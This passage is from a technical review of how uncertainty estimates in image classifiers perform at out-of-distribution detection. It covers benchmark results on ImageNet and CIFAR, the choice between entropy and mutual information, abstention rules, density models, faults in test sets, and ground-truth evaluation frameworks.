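Active-learning performance is also a poor substitute for a detection test. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods by active-learning performance had a correlation of only 0.34 with the near-OOD ranking. On DCIC and APPA-REAL, simpler scores such as entropy generally chose more useful images to label than even the true regret did. A label's value depends on how it changes the retrained model's predictions on all inputs, and labeling an unusual image with a large regret may do little to improve predictions on the others.

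### ImageNet and a thousand classes

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark with *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested more than twenty methods. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and NINCO, a hand-checked collection. The far-OOD sets were textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. The table shows the average AUROC over three runs. The credal method in the table returns a set of plausible predictive categorical distributions without assigning probabilities to them.

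| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

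Representing epistemic uncertainty improved detection modestly. The deep ensemble improved on a single network by 0.04 on far-OOD images and by less than 0.01 on near-OOD ones. On the near-OOD sets, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble, although it uses only one network and so can't measure disagreement between networks.

The Posterior Network was the worst method in the benchmark, and evidential deep learning did worse than the single network. Hofman and colleagues read this as support for the argument that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. But several methods of other kinds scored below evidential deep learning on one or both tests. The evidential methods were much closer to the single network on CIFAR-10, where the scores on near-OOD images were 0.872 for the single network, 0.861 for evidential deep learning and 0.837 for the Posterior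 Network. One possible reason for the larger gap on ImageNet is that a fixed penalty makes the target Dirichlet flatter as the number of classes grows.

Details of the set-up can matter more than the choice of method. A sub-ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.502 in the library's own benchmark. Paplhám and colleagues obtained 0.815 for a sub-ensemble using the same library and pair of datasets.

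### Disagreement compared with entropy

If disagreement is what reveals unfamiliar inputs, mutual information should detect them better than the entropy of the average prediction does. Raina and Schmah compared the two scores on small training sets, drawing 500 networks from an approximate posterior for each test. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
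|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Bayesian network, entropy of the average | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian network, mutual information | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Bayesian network, largest average logit | 0.935 | 0.926 |

On MNIST, averaging over the sampled networks improved detection a lot, but isolating their disagreement didn't improve it further. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was far worse than entropy. With textures as the unfamiliar inputs, mutual information scored 0.564, while the entropy of the same networks' average prediction scored 0.969.

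Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior. The CIFAR-10 networks had a simple Gaussian prior centred on pretrained weights, while the MNIST networks had a mixture of two Gaussians. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the prior, because the architecture, pretraining and images also differed. They do show that the sampled networks can agree on unfamiliar images while their average prediction is still uncertain enough for those images to be detected.

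Entropy and mutual information can also be too similar for the choice between them to matter. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet into average entropy and mutual information, and found rank correlations between the two of 0.78 to 0.99. Mutual information is meant to stay low on a familiar but ambiguous photograph, but with correlations this strong it will usually be high.

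Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a model has less experience with ambiguous images and should be more uncertain about how to label them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this imbalance could account for a correlation of at most 0.45, and concluded that the usual formulas do not separate the two kinds in practice.

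Paplhám and colleagues object that two estimates may be highly correlated because the true quantities are. On CIFAR-10H, the true data uncertainty (the entropy of the human labels) correlated at 0.87 with the true regret, because the networks erred most on images that people also found ambiguous. On APPA-REAL, the correlation was only about 0.1. A high correlation between two estimates therefore does not prove that they have failed, but the ImageNet values are still well above what Mucsányi and colleagues attributed to the data.

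### Confident errors and ambiguous photographs

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement in the scores will fix the underlying problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, while a detector has to decide whether the input came from the training distribution. A familiar input can be hard to label, and an unfamiliar one can look like a clear example of a known class.

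Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes but carry only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tested whether standard scores could distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the training set. The AUROC was only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images from the "striped" class of a texture dataset received about the same uncertainty as familiar photographs, so detection was close to chance.

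They also tested fourteen ImageNet models with four scores based on the logits. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the models accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Such a detector would be hard to use where unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 40% of them and 5% of the familiar ones, about one in thirteen flagged inputs is unfamiliar.

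The objection about ambiguous photographs applies mainly to entropy and the largest class probability. Mutual information is designed to avoid this problem by subtracting the average entropy, although the correlations on ImageNet suggest that the subtraction often achieves little. The objection about confident errors applies to all these scores, since neither entropy nor disagreement reveals an error that every sampled network makes confidently.

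Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that receives labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. No real detector has such examples. On difficult datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups completely. With features from the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error (1 minus the AUROC) was still more than 5% between ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD.

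Real detectors fell well short of the oracle. One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Restricting the distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others. This is expected from the density ratio, since the best score changes with p_ood(x).

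Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The oracle also uses the features of only one network. The members of a deep ensemble can learn different features, and their disagreement may carry information that no single member has. The case against epistemic uncertainty depends instead on Li and colleagues' argument that it collapses as training data grow. That argument holds only under certain conditions on the prior and the architecture.

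### Abstaining instead of detecting

One reply is that many users only need the system to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the input comes from a new distribution. In their own language experiment, Li and colleagues took a model trained on MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether its uncertainty could be used to detect sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. At the usual threshold, the model accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs as familiar. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so for these users, accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model then labels it wrongly.

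For abstention on in-distribution inputs, the best score is the expected loss, which is the sum of the true data uncertainty A(x) and the regret E(x). Paplhám and colleagues prove a more general result for a user who wants to accept as many inputs as possible while limiting both the average loss and the average regret. The best rule accepts an input if

(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ

where λ lies between ½ and 1 and, like the threshold τ, depends on the limits. At λ = ½ the rule uses the total expected loss, and at λ = 1 it uses only the regret.

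Two photographs illustrate the choice. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model correctly predicts an even split, so A is 0.69 nats and E is zero. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is zero and E is 0.60 nats. A user who wants few errors should reject the first photograph before the second, and one who wants to reject only avoidable errors should do the opposite. The order switches when λ is about 0.54. If both photographs come from the training distribution, as they could, an OOD detector should flag neither.

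The best score changes again when some inputs are unfamiliar and accepting one has a cost. Suppose that a share π of inputs is OOD, accepting one of them costs c, and abstaining costs δ, which is less than c. Let T(x) be the expected loss at x if the input is in-distribution. Comparing the expected cost of accepting with the cost of abstaining shows that the system should accept x only if

T(x) + (c − δ) [π / (1 − π)] p_ood(x) / p_in(x) ≤ δ

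With π = 0.1, c = 1 and δ = 0.3, the rule accepts an input with an expected loss of 0.05 only if the density ratio is at most 3.2. The rule therefore needs both the classifier's uncertainty and the density ratio.

Under this reply, a car at night that the classifier still recognises no longer counts as a missed detection. But if every sampled network calls a dog a truck, the result is still a confident error, and a system that abstains only when its uncertainty is high will accept it.

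### Density models have failures of their own

An alternative is to model p_in(x) directly and flag inputs with low density, but this uses only the denominator of the ideal score, which is a ratio. In Li and colleagues' example, where familiar inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one with mean 2, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.921. A perfectly fitted density model reaches only 0.855, because it also flags familiar inputs with large negative values. A badly fitted model, with its mean at −1 instead of 0, reaches 0.919. As the model's mean moves further left, its AUROC approaches that of the ratio, even though the fit keeps getting worse.

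Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real image features. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The fit got worse at every step, but detection improved. When they trained normalizing flows on celebrity photographs, a better fit did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, also failed at detection when they used its training loss as the score.

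DDU, which scores inputs by feature density, was the best of the fourteen methods on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD images for ImageNet its AUROC of 0.681 was well below an ordinary network's.

### Faults in the test sets

Errors in the benchmarks also affect these numbers. Several popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from the ImageNet classes, so a model's score falls when it confidently and correctly recognises one of them. If a share s of the images labelled unfamiliar are actually familiar, a perfect detector can reach an AUROC of only about 1 − s/2, which is 0.90 when s is 20%. Hofman and colleagues therefore included NINCO, whose creators checked each of its 5,879 images for ImageNet objects. NINCO's creators also published cleaned samples from eleven older test sets.

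Another fault is that a detector can succeed by recognising an image's source. For the age-guessing task, Paplhám and colleagues collected faces with no age to guess, such as those of dolls, animals and drawings. The fourteen methods detected them with AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675. A linear classifier trained on the same features to separate these faces from the original photographs reached 0.983, so the features contained information that the scores did not use. However, a similar classifier reached 0.936 when separating the original photographs from ordinary human faces in the new collection, so much of the apparent unfamiliarity was a difference in photographic style between the two sources.

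Some benchmarks also count covariate shift as OOD. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions, such as noise and blur, that leave the labels unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance detected these images best, but it was the only method tuned on corruptions of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. DDU ranked last, with an AUROC of 0.675. A high rank on this test is desirable only for users who want covariate shift flagged.

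### Testing scores against a known answer

Several researchers now propose testing uncertainty estimates directly instead of through OOD detection. For classification, Paplhám and colleagues suggest using datasets with repeated labels. They combine a method's two estimates, allowing any weights, and measure how closely the result approaches the best possible trade-offs between accepted inputs, loss and regret. On most of their datasets, the best combination was only 3% to 9% closer to those trade-offs than the better single estimate. This small gain may reflect the datasets as much as the methods, because on most of the datasets the true loss and the true regret ranked the images in nearly the same order.

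Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to using the true regret as the standard. With little data, a predictor may be right by luck, and its regret is then zero although nothing in the training set justified the prediction. They instead average the regret over all the functions that remain plausible given the data. Under squared loss, this average has two parts:

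epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (average function − prediction)²

Suppose the plausible values at an input are 0 and 2, with equal probability, and the model predicts 2. The regret is 0 if the true value is 2 and 4 if it is 0, so the average regret is 2. Half of that comes from the variance and half from the gap between the prediction and the mean of 1. Disagreement between sampled models can at best estimate the variance, not the gap, which arises when the prior is wrong or the approximation to the posterior is poor.

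Calculating this standard requires knowing the exact set of plausible functions, so Wizgall and colleagues took real inputs from 13 tabular datasets and generated artificial targets from known priors, including Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. They compared 17 methods with the exact answer under different kinds of noise and data coverage. Most methods tracked the variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, and so missed the error in their average prediction. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the full epistemic uncertainty.

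Wizgall and colleagues accept that even a perfect uncertainty estimate might not solve OOD detection. Every input in their framework has a numerical target, so the framework measures ignorance of the target's correct value and does not cover inputs from new classes.
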